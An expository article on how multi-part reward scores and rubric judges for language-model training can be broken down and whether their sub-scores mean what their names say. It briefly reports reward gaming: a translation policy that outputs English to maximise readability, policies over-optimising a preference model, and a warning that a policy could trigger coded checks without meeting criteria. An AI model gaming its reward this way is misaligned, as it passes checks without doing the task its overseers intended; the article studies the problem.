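ArmoRM's terms add up exactly to its total. In the documentation for the released model, Wang and colleagues include code that checks this to within 0.001. Their example prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the three weights furthest from zero are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The prompt has nothing to do with code, but the weighting network learned whichever weights best predicted preferences, so a large weight does not imply that the named quality is relevant to the prompt.

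Training had three stages:

1. Wang and colleagues took the language model from an existing reward model, which had learned from preferences with the Bradley–Terry rule. They did not change it further.
2. They fitted the layer with 19 outputs to the attribute ratings.
3. They trained the weighting network on ten datasets of preferences, again with the Bradley–Terry rule, and left everything else fixed.

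The attribute names matter only in the second stage. The first stage trained the internal features to predict overall preference, and the third chose weights for the same purpose.

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. This is evidence that the total score predicts preferences, but their paper does not test whether each output tracks the quality it is named after. ArmoRM's documentation compares predictions with real ratings for a single response, and all five HelpSteer predictions were too low, by 0.1 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Even a close match over many responses would leave some doubt about whether the outputs track separate qualities, because a rater's overall impression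 can influence the rating of each quality (the halo effect).

### Training on attributes and preferences together

Attribute ratings are expensive to collect from people and often poor when they come from a language model, while preferences are plentiful. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried training an attribute model and a preference model separately and combining their scores. In one best-of-N test, selecting responses by the combined score gave worse results than using an ordinary preference model alone. They attributed this to the weak attribute model.

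Their solution, SMORM, is a single network that outputs an overall preference score and a set of attribute scores. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley–Terry error on preference pairs and the squared error on attribute ratings. Both errors adjust the whole network, whereas ArmoRM's attribute ratings changed only the final layer. The preference pairs and attribute ratings need not cover the same responses or even the same prompts.

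Zhang and colleagues calculate the total in three ways, and only one of them gives a complete breakdown. SMORM-L averages the attribute scores, so the total consists entirely of those scores, weighted equally. SMORM-F uses only the preference output. It gives attribute scores alongside the total but doesn't use them to calculate it, so they explain the total only to the extent that they agree with it. SMORM-M averages the preference and attribute outputs, so part of its total comes from a preference score that has no breakdown.

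A theorem in the paper addresses how far the two agree. Let s be the preference score of a response and m the average of its predicted attribute scores. After ideal training,

m(x, y) ≥ c · s(x, y) − ε

for some constants c and ε that are not negative. The theorem assumes that the network's internal features are bounded and sufficiently varied, and that high attribute ratings tend to go with the features that distinguish preferred responses. A high preference score then guarantees a minimum for the attribute average.

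The guarantee covers only the average of the attribute scores, so a response can still score badly on one attribute, such as honesty. A higher preference score also raises the minimum for that average without necessarily raising the average itself. Suppose c = 1 and ε = 0.5, and two responses have preference scores of 2.0 and 1.8. Their attribute averages must be at least 1.5 and 1.3, but they could be 1.6 and 1.9, in which case the response with the higher preference score has the lower average. Because the features are bounded, both scores are too, so a large enough ε always satisfies the inequality. The result is informative only when ε is small, which the theorem does not establish.

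According to a second theorem, joint training predicts both kinds of score with a smaller average squared error than separate training does, given enough data. The experimental results are largely consistent with this. With 20,000 rated responses and 40,000 preference pairs, joint training raised the RewardBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model's attribute average from 66.0 to 79.9, and that of a smaller model's preference output from 64.2 to 71.0. Scores fell in some individual categories. With a different set of ratings, for example, the larger model's attribute average dropped from 65.1 to 61.0 on difficult chat prompts. An 8-billion-parameter version with prompt-based weights matched ArmoRM's accuracy, although ArmoRM was trained on about 29 times as many rated examples.

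Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models and scored the responses with a separate reward model that stood in for human judgement. With an ordinary preference model, the responses improved and then got worse by this measure, even as the score used in training kept rising. With SMORM, the responses kept improving.

These experiments also measure only the accuracy of total scores on preference benchmarks, which cannot show why the attribute average became more accurate. Each output may have become better at predicting its own attribute, or all the outputs may have moved closer to overall preference, which would make them less useful as separate reasons.

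### A judge that checks each criterion

A rubric judge takes a prompt, a response and a written criterion, and returns a verdict on whether the response meets the criterion. An ordinary program then adds up the points, as in the weighted version of Gunjal and colleagues' method. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the normalised score as

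R(x, y) = Σ w_j z_j / Σ w_j,

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the terms add up to it exactly. A criterion that only one of two responses meets contributes its full share of the total weight to the difference between them.

The judge in *RuACT* (2026), a system for training with rubrics, gives no partial credit, so a response that meets two parts of a three-part criterion gets the same zero as one that meets none. This judge does not receive the criteria's weights, which the program applies afterwards. But the training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) receives each criterion's weight along with its text, so the weights could in principle influence its verdicts.

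Some judges return a probability instead of a yes or no. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier to read such probabilities from a language model's internal state, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers. Rewards from a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long to judge responses. In a breakdown from such a classifier, a sub-score of 0.6 is the estimated probability that the response meets the criterion, not the fraction of the criterion it meets.

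Many rubrics also contain criteria with negative points, which describe faults. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula for these. It adds the points for every criterion that is present, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points. Suppose a patient with a penicillin allergy asks about an infection, and a judge grades two responses:

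| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Contribution to B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor today | +5 | Present | Absent | −0.625 |
| Suggests an antibiotic that is safe with the allergy | +3 | Absent | Present | +0.375 |
| Recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning | −4 | Present | Absent | +0.500 |
| Total | | 0.125 | 0.375 | +0.250 |

Xie and colleagues instead turn the fault "recommends amoxicillin" into a requirement to avoid recommending it, with a positive weight of the same size. The scores are then 5/12 for A and 7/12 for B, and the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17. Given the same verdicts, the two methods always rank responses in the same order, because one score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

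The meaning of a verdict also differs between methods. In *MetaRubric* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, "true" for a criterion with negative points means that the fault is present. Under the method of Xie and colleagues, a positive verdict always means that the response complied. A reader who doesn't know which rule applies could mistake a tick that marks a dangerous recommendation for a point in the response's favour.

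### From verdicts to preferences

Comparing two responses' totals on the same rubric turns verdicts on individual criteria into a preference, or a tie if the totals are equal. The preference isn't enough to recover the verdicts, because many different sets of verdicts lead to the same preference.

Suppose a rubric gives two points for a correct final answer and one for sound reasoning. Each response can receive four combinations of verdicts, so a pair of responses, A and B, can receive sixteen. Four of these are ties, and A wins in six. In one of the six, only A has the correct answer and only B has sound reasoning. In another, A has sound reasoning and B has neither. Someone who knows only that A won can't tell which of the six occurred. With ten criteria, a pair can receive more than a million combinations.

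Some rubric judges compare two responses side by side and report only which is better overall. Liu and Wang (2026) write in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that such judges are awkward to use in training, because many training methods need a separate score for each response. Their judge scores one response at a time and checks mechanical requirements, such as word limits, by running code.

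Liu and Wang's total also shows that sub-scores can add up exactly without every criterion being able to offset every other. They score hard rules 0 or 1 and principles from 0 to 100. The total is the number of hard rules met plus the average principle score divided by 101. The second part is always less than 1, so better principle scores can never make up for one more broken rule. Principles affect the ranking only when two responses meet the same number of hard rules.

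Other scoring rules do not add up sub-scores. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares ways of turning a checklist into a pass or fail. When a report had to pass every check, only 5.6% of correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4%, even though the answers to the individual checks were the same. Under the stricter rule, a report that fails two checks would still fail if only one of the failures were corrected, so neither check has a definite share of the result.

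### One criterion at a time or all at once

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call containing the prompt, the response and that criterion, or it can receive the full list and return all its verdicts in one call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes separate calls as the current default. In training, however, the single call is common. The judges in *RuACT*, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) all receive the full list.

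The obvious reason to score all the criteria in one call is cost, although cost doesn't rise in proportion to the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that separate calls cost 1.82 times as much as a single call for one judge and 1.56 times for another. The judge has to write a verdict for every criterion either way, and providers charge less for text repeated from one call to the next. Without that discount, the ratios would have been 2.36 and 1.83.

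Separate calls appear to be more reliable. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on individual criteria, found them more accurate, possibly because a judge is more likely to miss something in a long list. The study of rubric interference kept the response and the criterion fixed and changed only the other criteria on the list. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model it tested, about 89% of verdicts on medical conversations were the same in both procedures. Because each conversation had up to ten criteria, all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation can't explain these differences, since each model's verdicts were the same at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated an evaluation. Changing the order of the list could also reverse a verdict.

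The researchers then trained judges to give the same verdicts on a full list as they gave in separate calls. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, complete agreement on scientific questions rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on the medical conversations. A judge can also make the same mistake in both procedures, so agreement between them does not show that the verdicts are right.

When a single call produces all the sub-scores, each may depend on which other criteria were on the list, even if the sub-scores add up exactly to the total. Removing the criterion for brevity could therefore change the same response's score for correctness. A criterion's contribution then partly reflects the rubric's design.

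### How widely developers use rubric rewards, and how interpretable they are

Rubric rewards are now common in published research on training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the use of rubrics in reinforcement learning, in preference training and in choosing examples for a model to imitate. Applications include medical consultation, legal judgement, creative writing, software engineering, and image and audio generation. Liu and Wang list six open datasets besides their own for training rubric generators and judges, the largest with 130,000 examples. Rubrics are attractive mainly because they make reinforcement learning possible for tasks whose answers a program can't check. Published papers do not show how much of the training of commercial models relies on rubrics.

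Proponents also value rubrics as explanations. Chen and colleagues write that explicit criteria "make evaluation interpretable, harder to distort, and actionable", and that they let developers diagnose failures rather than just observe them. Xie and colleagues claim only that a rubric identifies which criteria a response satisfied or violated, according to the judge. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a weighted sum shows which verdicts decided the ranking. Dhole and colleagues agree that a rubric is more interpretable than a single score, but note that the judge still decides what each criterion means and that a weighted sum treats the criteria as independent.

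This kind of breakdown does not explain the verdicts. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* returns only true or false for each criterion and is told not to explain. The judge in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* adds a one-sentence reason, but only after the verdict. A language model writes its output in order, so the reason cannot have helped produce the verdict.

Dhole and colleagues propose replacing the judge's verdicts with code. They had language models translate each criterion into a readable Python function that always gives the same response the same score. On three datasets, the best of these programs chose the preferred response 53%, 91% and 75% of the time, compared with 52%, 76% and 62% for a judge using the written criteria. Because the rules were visible, the researchers could see that one program declared a maximum of 20 points although its parts added up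 to 19. But they did not test whether people find the programs easier to understand, and they warn that a policy could learn to trigger the coded checks without meeting the criteria behind them.

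## How much did each term contribute to the preference?

A term contributes nothing to the preference between two responses if both get the same sub-score on it, however high that sub-score or large the term's weight. For example, if two answers to a medical question both name the right drug, the points for naming it may make up most of each total, but they don't explain why one answer beat the other.

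Ties of this kind are common. *RuACT* examined 122,768 cases from the training of a small model on medical questions. Each case covered one criterion and a group of responses to the same prompt. Every response met the criterion in 35.69% of cases, and none did in 25.19%. So in about 61% of cases, the criterion had no effect on the ranking within the group, whatever its weight. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the criteria that separate a model's responses are not necessarily the ones that people weighted most heavily.

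A contribution of zero means only that the scorer recorded no difference between the responses. When all the responses had passed a criterion, *RuACT* used another judge to rate from 0 to 1 how well each one satisfied it, and the ratings differed in 71% of these cases. Giving half of the criterion's weight to narrower criteria made some of these differences count toward the score, so two responses that tie on a broad criterion can differ on a more detailed version of it.

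### Comparing a response with a group

Training often compares each response with a group of responses rather than with just one other. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

Before that division, a term contributes its weight times the gap between the response's sub-score and the group's average sub-score. Suppose a criterion carries 0.2 of the total weight in a group of eight responses. If only one response meets it, that response gains 0.175 over the average. If seven meet it, the one that fails loses 0.175 and the others each gain only 0.025, even though they have the same sub-score as the one that met it in the first case.

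Over many responses, a term's influence depends on how much its sub-score varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that in large groups the correlation between a term R_i and the advantage A is

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ σ_i),

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the term, σ is that of the total, and X_i is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. For uncorrelated terms, this reduces to σ_i / σ. Two such terms with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost entirely determines which responses training encourages.

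Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for readability. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. One output, a simple sentence in English instead of Japanese, scored 0.99 for readability. The researchers attribute the imbalance to readability scores varying more than accuracy scores, which they measured while training another model on the same task. When they divided each term by its own standard deviation before adding them, the scores were 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A judge preferred this model's translations to those of the original model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the model trained on the plain sum.

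Giving accuracy a larger weight may not fix such a problem. According to *GDPO* (2026), when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

A judge's confidence can also change how much a criterion counts. Some judges return a continuous score instead of a yes or no, often the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". The score is positive if "yes" is more likely and negative if "no" is, and it moves further from zero as the judge's confidence increases. A judge may be very sure whether a response cites a source and much less sure whether it is tactful, so the citation criterion can count for more.

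Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure this with a quantity they call the reward gain. Let D_k be the judge's score on criterion k, and let Y_k be 1 if the response truly satisfies the criterion and 0 if not. The reward gain is the gap in the judge's average score between satisfied and unsatisfied responses:

Δ_k = E[D_k | Y_k = 1] − E[D_k | Y_k = 0].

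The averages cover the candidate responses to one prompt. The score of response i on criterion k is then exactly

D_ik = a_k + Δ_k Y_ik + ε_ik.

Here a_k is the average score of responses that fail the criterion. The residual ε_ik is this response's score minus the judge's average score for responses with the same true status. Satisfying a criterion with weight w_k therefore raises the expected total by w_kΔ_k, which is the criterion's effective weight.

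With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the share of satisfying responses that the judge passes minus the share of failing responses it passes. A perfect judge has a gain of 1 on every criterion. Fan and colleagues measured the gains of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on PointRubric, a dataset from Xie and colleagues with correct labels for every criterion. The gains of its yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The gains of its continuous scores averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.3, so equal weights gave the criteria very unequal influence.

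### Splitting the score gap into three parts

Suppose that K criteria have equal weights, and that each total R is the average of the judge's scores. Let t_k = Y_ik − Y_jk. This is 1 if only response i satisfies criterion k, −1 if only response j does, and 0 otherwise. When one total is subtracted from the other, a_k cancels because both responses have it:

R_i − R_j = (1/K) Σ [Δ_k t_k + ε_ik − ε_jk].

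The next step is to write each gain as the average gain Δ̄ plus its distance from that average, Δ_k = Δ̄ + (Δ_k − Δ̄). The values of t_k add up to S_i − S_j, the difference in the number of criteria that the two responses satisfy. This gives

R_i − R_j = B + G + E, where

- B = Δ̄ (S_i − S_j) / K is the base signal,
- G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄) t_k is the gain imbalance,
- E = (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk) is the residual.

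If response i satisfies more criteria than response j, the base signal favours i as long as the average gain is positive. The gain imbalance can favour either response. It depends only on the gains of the criteria that just one of them satisfies, because criteria that both satisfy cancel out.

In an example with three equally weighted criteria and no residuals, the gains are 1, 2 and 6, so the average gain is 3. Response i satisfies the first two criteria, and response j satisfies only the third.

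| Criterion | Gain | Satisfied by | Part of B | Part of G | Contribution to i − j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | i | +1 | −0.67 | +0.33 |
| Second | 2 | i | +1 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Third | 6 | j | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | | | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The base signal is +1 and the imbalance is −2, so j wins by 1 despite satisfying fewer criteria. The last column, an ordinary breakdown, correctly shows that the third criterion decided the result, but not why it counted for so much. Someone who saw only the contributions and the equal weights might conclude that j was exceptionally good on that criterion, when the judge was just more decisive about it. Whether j's win is a mistake depends on the purpose of the rubric. Fan and colleagues treat it as one because they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria satisfied.

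### How gain imbalance affects rankings

Fan and colleagues tested how much the imbalance matters by taking pairs in which one response satisfied more criteria than the other and checking whether the judge gave that response the higher total. They grouped the pairs by whether the imbalance favoured the better response (G > 0) or the worse one (G < 0).

| Judge | Dataset | Correct when G > 0 | Correct when G < 0 |
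|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

Some gap is expected because a negative G, by definition, reduces the better response's lead. The figures measure how often this changes the winner. They cover only groups in which every criterion was satisfied by some responses but not others, since the gain is otherwise undefined. That left 303 of 417 groups in PointRubric but only 121 of 565 in RubricHub-6, whose labels came from a model rather than people.

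Subtracting a_k from each score and dividing by Δ_k gives every criterion the same gain. This correction works in the three-criterion case, where i then wins by a third of a point. On the real data, it made rankings based on continuous scores worse, even though Fan and colleagues calculated the gains from the correct labels, which developers usually lack. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 21.95% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. For rankings based on yes-or-no verdicts, the share changed by less than a percentage point in either direction.

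The reason is that dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. Suppose the gains are again 1, 2 and 6, i satisfies only the third criterion, and j satisfies none. On the first criterion, the judge scores j higher by 1.5 even though neither response satisfies it. Before the adjustment, i leads by (6 − 1.5)/3 = 1.5. Afterwards, i's real advantage falls from 6 to 1, but the judge's error stays at 1.5 because the first criterion had a gain of 1, so j wins by about 0.17. A small gain can mean that the judge hardly distinguishes satisfied from unsatisfied responses, and equalising the gains gives such a criterion more influence.

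Fan and colleagues instead limit the influence of any single score. Their method sorts a group's scores into a low and a high cluster and replaces scores beyond either cluster's median with that median. Across both judges and datasets, it corrected 74 of the pairs and spoiled 35, and in 58 of the corrected pairs the imbalance had favoured the worse response. It would not help in the three-criterion case because, if unsatisfied criteria score 0, the 6 forms its own high cluster and stays unchanged.

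PointRubric's official weights, 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones, did not reliably improve rankings either. Fan and colleagues compared them with equal weights for two judges and five ways of combining scores. The official weights improved the rankings in four of the ten settings, worsened them in four and made no difference in two, even though the same weights defined the correct ranking in that test.

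### Many breakdowns fit the same totals

So far, the designer has defined the terms in advance. A developer who has only the totals cannot recover the terms, because adding any function of the prompt and response to one term and subtracting the same function from another leaves every total, and therefore every preference, unchanged.

The two responses from the first worked example show how much this can change an explanation. Let f be 0 for A and 0.15 for B, and move it from brevity to correctness. The table gives the weighted sub-scores before and after.

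| Term | A, before | B, before | A − B, before | A, after | B, after | A − B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Clarity | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Brevity | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Total | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.05 |

B won because it was briefer, despite being less correct, according to the first breakdown, and because it was more correct, despite being less brief, according to the second. The terms in both breakdowns add up exactly to the total scores, so we couldn't tell which breakdown is right from any record of those totals. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, describe "an endless array of different decompositions" of any reward. Some are useless, such as n equal terms of R/n, or one term that contains the whole reward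 and others that are always zero.

Models that learn several rewards from preferences have a similar problem. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, represent each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of shared components. For example, a user's reward of 0.6r_1 + 0.5r_2 can also be written as 0.6(r_1 + r_2) − 0.1r_2, with r_1 + r_2 and r_2 as the components. r_2 counts for a response in the first form and against it in the second. Any reversible remixing of the components, with a matching change to the weights, fits the data equally well. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined direction for the population or for a user, not the individual components, because remixing does not change the combined direction.

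Richer feedback does not necessarily show how much each term contributed to a preference. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let a person mark two options as incomparable when each is better in some respect. In their model, the probability of each answer depends only on the sum of the options' differences on each objective and on how widely those differences are spread. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, swapping their rewards leaves both quantities unchanged, so the answers cannot show which learned reward is for speed and which is for safety. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations of the rewards also leave both quantities unchanged, and each rotation mixes the objectives in different proportions.

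Credit is also hard to divide when terms interact. Suppose a scorer gives one extra point to responses that are both correct and clear. A breakdown could divide that point among correctness, clarity, and a separate term for the combination. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose leaving in the combined term only what the simpler terms cannot represent. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the population of responses. If correctness and clarity are independent and half of the responses are clear, being correct earns an average of 0.5 points from the bonus. If 90% are clear, it earns 0.9 from the same scorer. Lengerich and colleagues found that effects before and after this adjustment could contradict each other, so they recommend specifying the distribution of the data before interpreting a model's terms.

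A rubric avoids most of this ambiguity because its criteria define in advance what each term covers, but the contributions still depend on how the designer divided the criteria. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which an answer with the wrong capital of France scores higher than the correct answer because it earns credit for a heading and a friendly closing. In another example, a response gets credit three times for one recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. Merging those criteria into one would cut the recommendation's contribution to a third without changing the response.

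### Rules for choosing a split

If the totals allow many splits, a developer needs another reason to choose one. Grimm and Singh looked for rewards that an agent can obtain independently, so that pursuing one does not also earn it another. They tested this on a small grid with a reward in each corner. The method gave each corner its own term when they asked for four terms, and grouped the corners by halves of the grid when they asked for two. Both results were sensible descriptions of the same reward, and the researchers chose how many terms each contained.

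Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD²*, proposed a rule based on the information that each sub-reward needs. In their main example, an agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. Predicting the treasure reward requires the positions of the agent and the treasure, but not that of the monster. Some other ways of splitting the total reward r need more information:

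| First sub-reward | Second sub-reward | First depends on | Second depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/2 | r/2 | Everything | Everything |
| r | 0 | Everything | Nothing |
| r + f(agent) | −f(agent) | Everything | Agent |
| Monster + half of treasure | Half of treasure | Everything | Agent, treasure |
| Monster | Treasure | Agent, monster | Agent, treasure |

For each sub-reward r_i, Lin and colleagues define s_i as the least informative set of features that predicts r_i as well as the full state does. They then choose the split that minimises

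Σ H(s_i), subject to Σ r_i = r and no s_i being contained in another.

H is entropy, a measure of information. The condition rules out the first four splits in the table because, in each of them, the first sub-reward depends on everything the second does. The last split is the only one in which each sub-reward depends on something the other doesn't.

The rule narrows the choice of split but can still leave infinitely many. Lin and colleagues point out that swapping the two sub-rewards gives another valid split. A more serious ambiguity arises in the last row, where both sub-rewards already depend on the agent's position, so any function of that position can move from one to the other without changing either list.

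The method recovered the intended split in this small game, even though it was trained only on the total reward. When the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at the same moment, the total was 0, and the method predicted sub-rewards of 1.92 and −1.84. It separated the rewards less cleanly in the Atari game Gopher. In two examples of catching a gopher, which earned 0.8, the term associated with filling holes received 0.21 and 0.24, more than a quarter of the reward.

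The developer must also choose the number of terms and how to balance compactness, separation and an accurate total, and these choices affect the result. Exact entropies take too much computation for images, so Lin and colleagues use approximations. In the NeurIPS reviews of *RD²* (2020), one reviewer objected that the method ignores how the environment changes over time. Another found it unclear how sensitive the results were to settings and starting conditions, and a third asked what would happen with more terms than sources of reward. The authors' reply satisfied the reviewers on many points, and NeurIPS published the paper.

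Lin and colleagues tested the rule only on games, where different rewards often come from different objects. Written responses are harder to divide this way, because correctness and clarity may both depend on every sentence. A compact split may also misrepresent how the reward arose. If a designer wrote a reward with heavily overlapping terms, the rule would favour a more compact breakdown than the real one.

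### Comparing contributions across prompts

Contributions are easiest to interpret when two responses answer the same prompt. Some scorers, such as ArmoRM, set new weights for each prompt, and *Not All Criteria Matter* likewise estimates weights from the prompt and rubric alone. The same difference in quality can then produce different contributions on different prompts. Suppose one response beats another on clarity by 0.4 on an essay request, and a second pair has the same gap on a mathematics problem. If clarity has a weight of 0.5 for the essay and 0.1 for the problem, its contributions are 0.20 and 0.04. A reader must see the weights and gaps separately to know that this difference comes entirely from the weights, and not from the mathematics responses being more alike in clarity.

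Rubrics that differ from prompt to prompt cause the same problem, even when the weights look consistent. Gunjal and colleagues always give an "Essential" item a weight of 1.0, but that item is worth a fifth of the score if the weights in its rubric add up to 5, and a twelfth if they add up to 12.

Scores that a model learns only from preferences cannot be compared across prompts without further assumptions. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a model could add a different constant to each prompt's scores and fit the preferences equally well. A response with a total of 0.7 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a total of 0.5 on another.

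Averaging does not remove these effects. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) divides each answer's score among the four sections of its rubric and averages each section's contribution over many tasks. The paper cautions that the size of these contributions reflects the number of criteria in each section and their weights. A section that contributes 10 points on average may have earned all 10 of its available points, or 10 out of 40.

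## Does a sub-score measure what its name says?

The contributions in a breakdown show how much each sub-score counted, but not whether the sub-score called "clarity" measures clarity. A judge might give high clarity scores to long answers, or to answers it scores highly on everything else. The contributions would still add up exactly to the total reward, but the breakdown would be wrong to attribute part of it to clarity.

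A sub-score that measures what its name says has what psychologists call construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or clarity. Scores on a valid test measure that quality and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

### A two-part test

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn this idea into a test for judges with two conditions. An edit that leaves the named quality unchanged should leave the verdict unchanged, and an edit that changes the quality should change the verdict. For a judge J, a text x and its edited version Tx, they define

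- S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)], over edits that preserve the quality,
- R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], over edits that change it.

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge scores 1 on each. The criterion determines which group an edit belongs to, regardless of the edit's size. Rewriting a whole paragraph in a formal style can leave its accuracy unchanged, while replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false.

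Neither S nor R is informative alone. A judge that returns the same verdict for every text has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless judges 0.5, so the researchers always report both numbers. Most earlier studies of judges measured only invariance, for example by checking whether verdicts shifted with length or formatting.

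### How seven judges did

The researchers applied the test to one quality, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. One language model edited the sentences, and a model from a different family checked the edits. Three people independently decided whether each of 478 edits had made the sentence claim more than the evidence supported. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three people confirmed its intended effect. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not. The seven judges, tested across four domains, came from model families that had neither written nor checked the edits.

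S and R also depend on the cut-off that turns a judge's score into a verdict. A cut-off that makes verdicts change less often raises S and lowers R. To compare the judges fairly, the researchers asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off for each at which S was at least 0.90.

On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all the edits that should not matter, but also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed them. R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges were small or low-cost models, so stronger models might do better.

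The value of S is probably too favorable. The researchers planned five types of harmless edit but dropped the two that made sentences longer, because annotators disagreed about whether those edits changed the claim. S therefore covers changes of format, formality and word order, but not length, which is one of the best-documented influences on judges. R may be somewhat too low, since a judge's grades may be too coarse to reflect a small change.

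### Wider claims and stronger claims

The edits exaggerated claims in two ways. For example, in the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with migraine", replacing "adults with migraine" with "anyone with a headache" widens the claim's scope to cover more cases. Removing "may" increases its strength by making the same claim with more certainty.

| Edit | Kind | Share of verdicts that changed |
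|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding a word such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |

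R averaged 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. It was higher for scope with all seven judges, though by only 0.003 for one of them. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that deleting a hedge or a condition leaves no word behind to signal the change. But deleting a condition changed more verdicts than two of the scope edits did, so this explanation is incomplete. Another grouping of the edits, which the researchers tried after seeing the results, explained more of the variation (50% versus 40%). The paper's abstract also reports that asking a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but its main text lists that experiment as not yet measured.

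The low R is a direct reason to doubt any term that covers caution or overclaiming, such as a rubric item requiring a medical answer to acknowledge uncertainty. It doesn't estimate R for clarity or brevity. The test also needs small edits whose effect people agree on, and these may be hard to write for a quality like creativity. For any term, S puts no limit on R, so even a very stable sub-score may not respond to the quality it is named after.

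High accuracy on preference benchmarks also doesn't show that a sub-score measures what its name says. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also reports on simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They picked the preferred response in 62.4% of pairs from RewardBench and 67.4% of pairs from MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. A reward model could get part of its benchmark score in the same way.

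### The halo effect

A sub-score can also respond to the wrong quality. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in human ratings in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings were more closely correlated than Thorndike thought the qualities themselves could be. He concluded that an officer's general impression of a man had influenced every rating, an effect he likened to a halo.

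*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language-model judges, which tended to give a response similar scores on several criteria even when it was objectively weaker on some of them. The tendency was strong for creative writing and weaker for role-playing.

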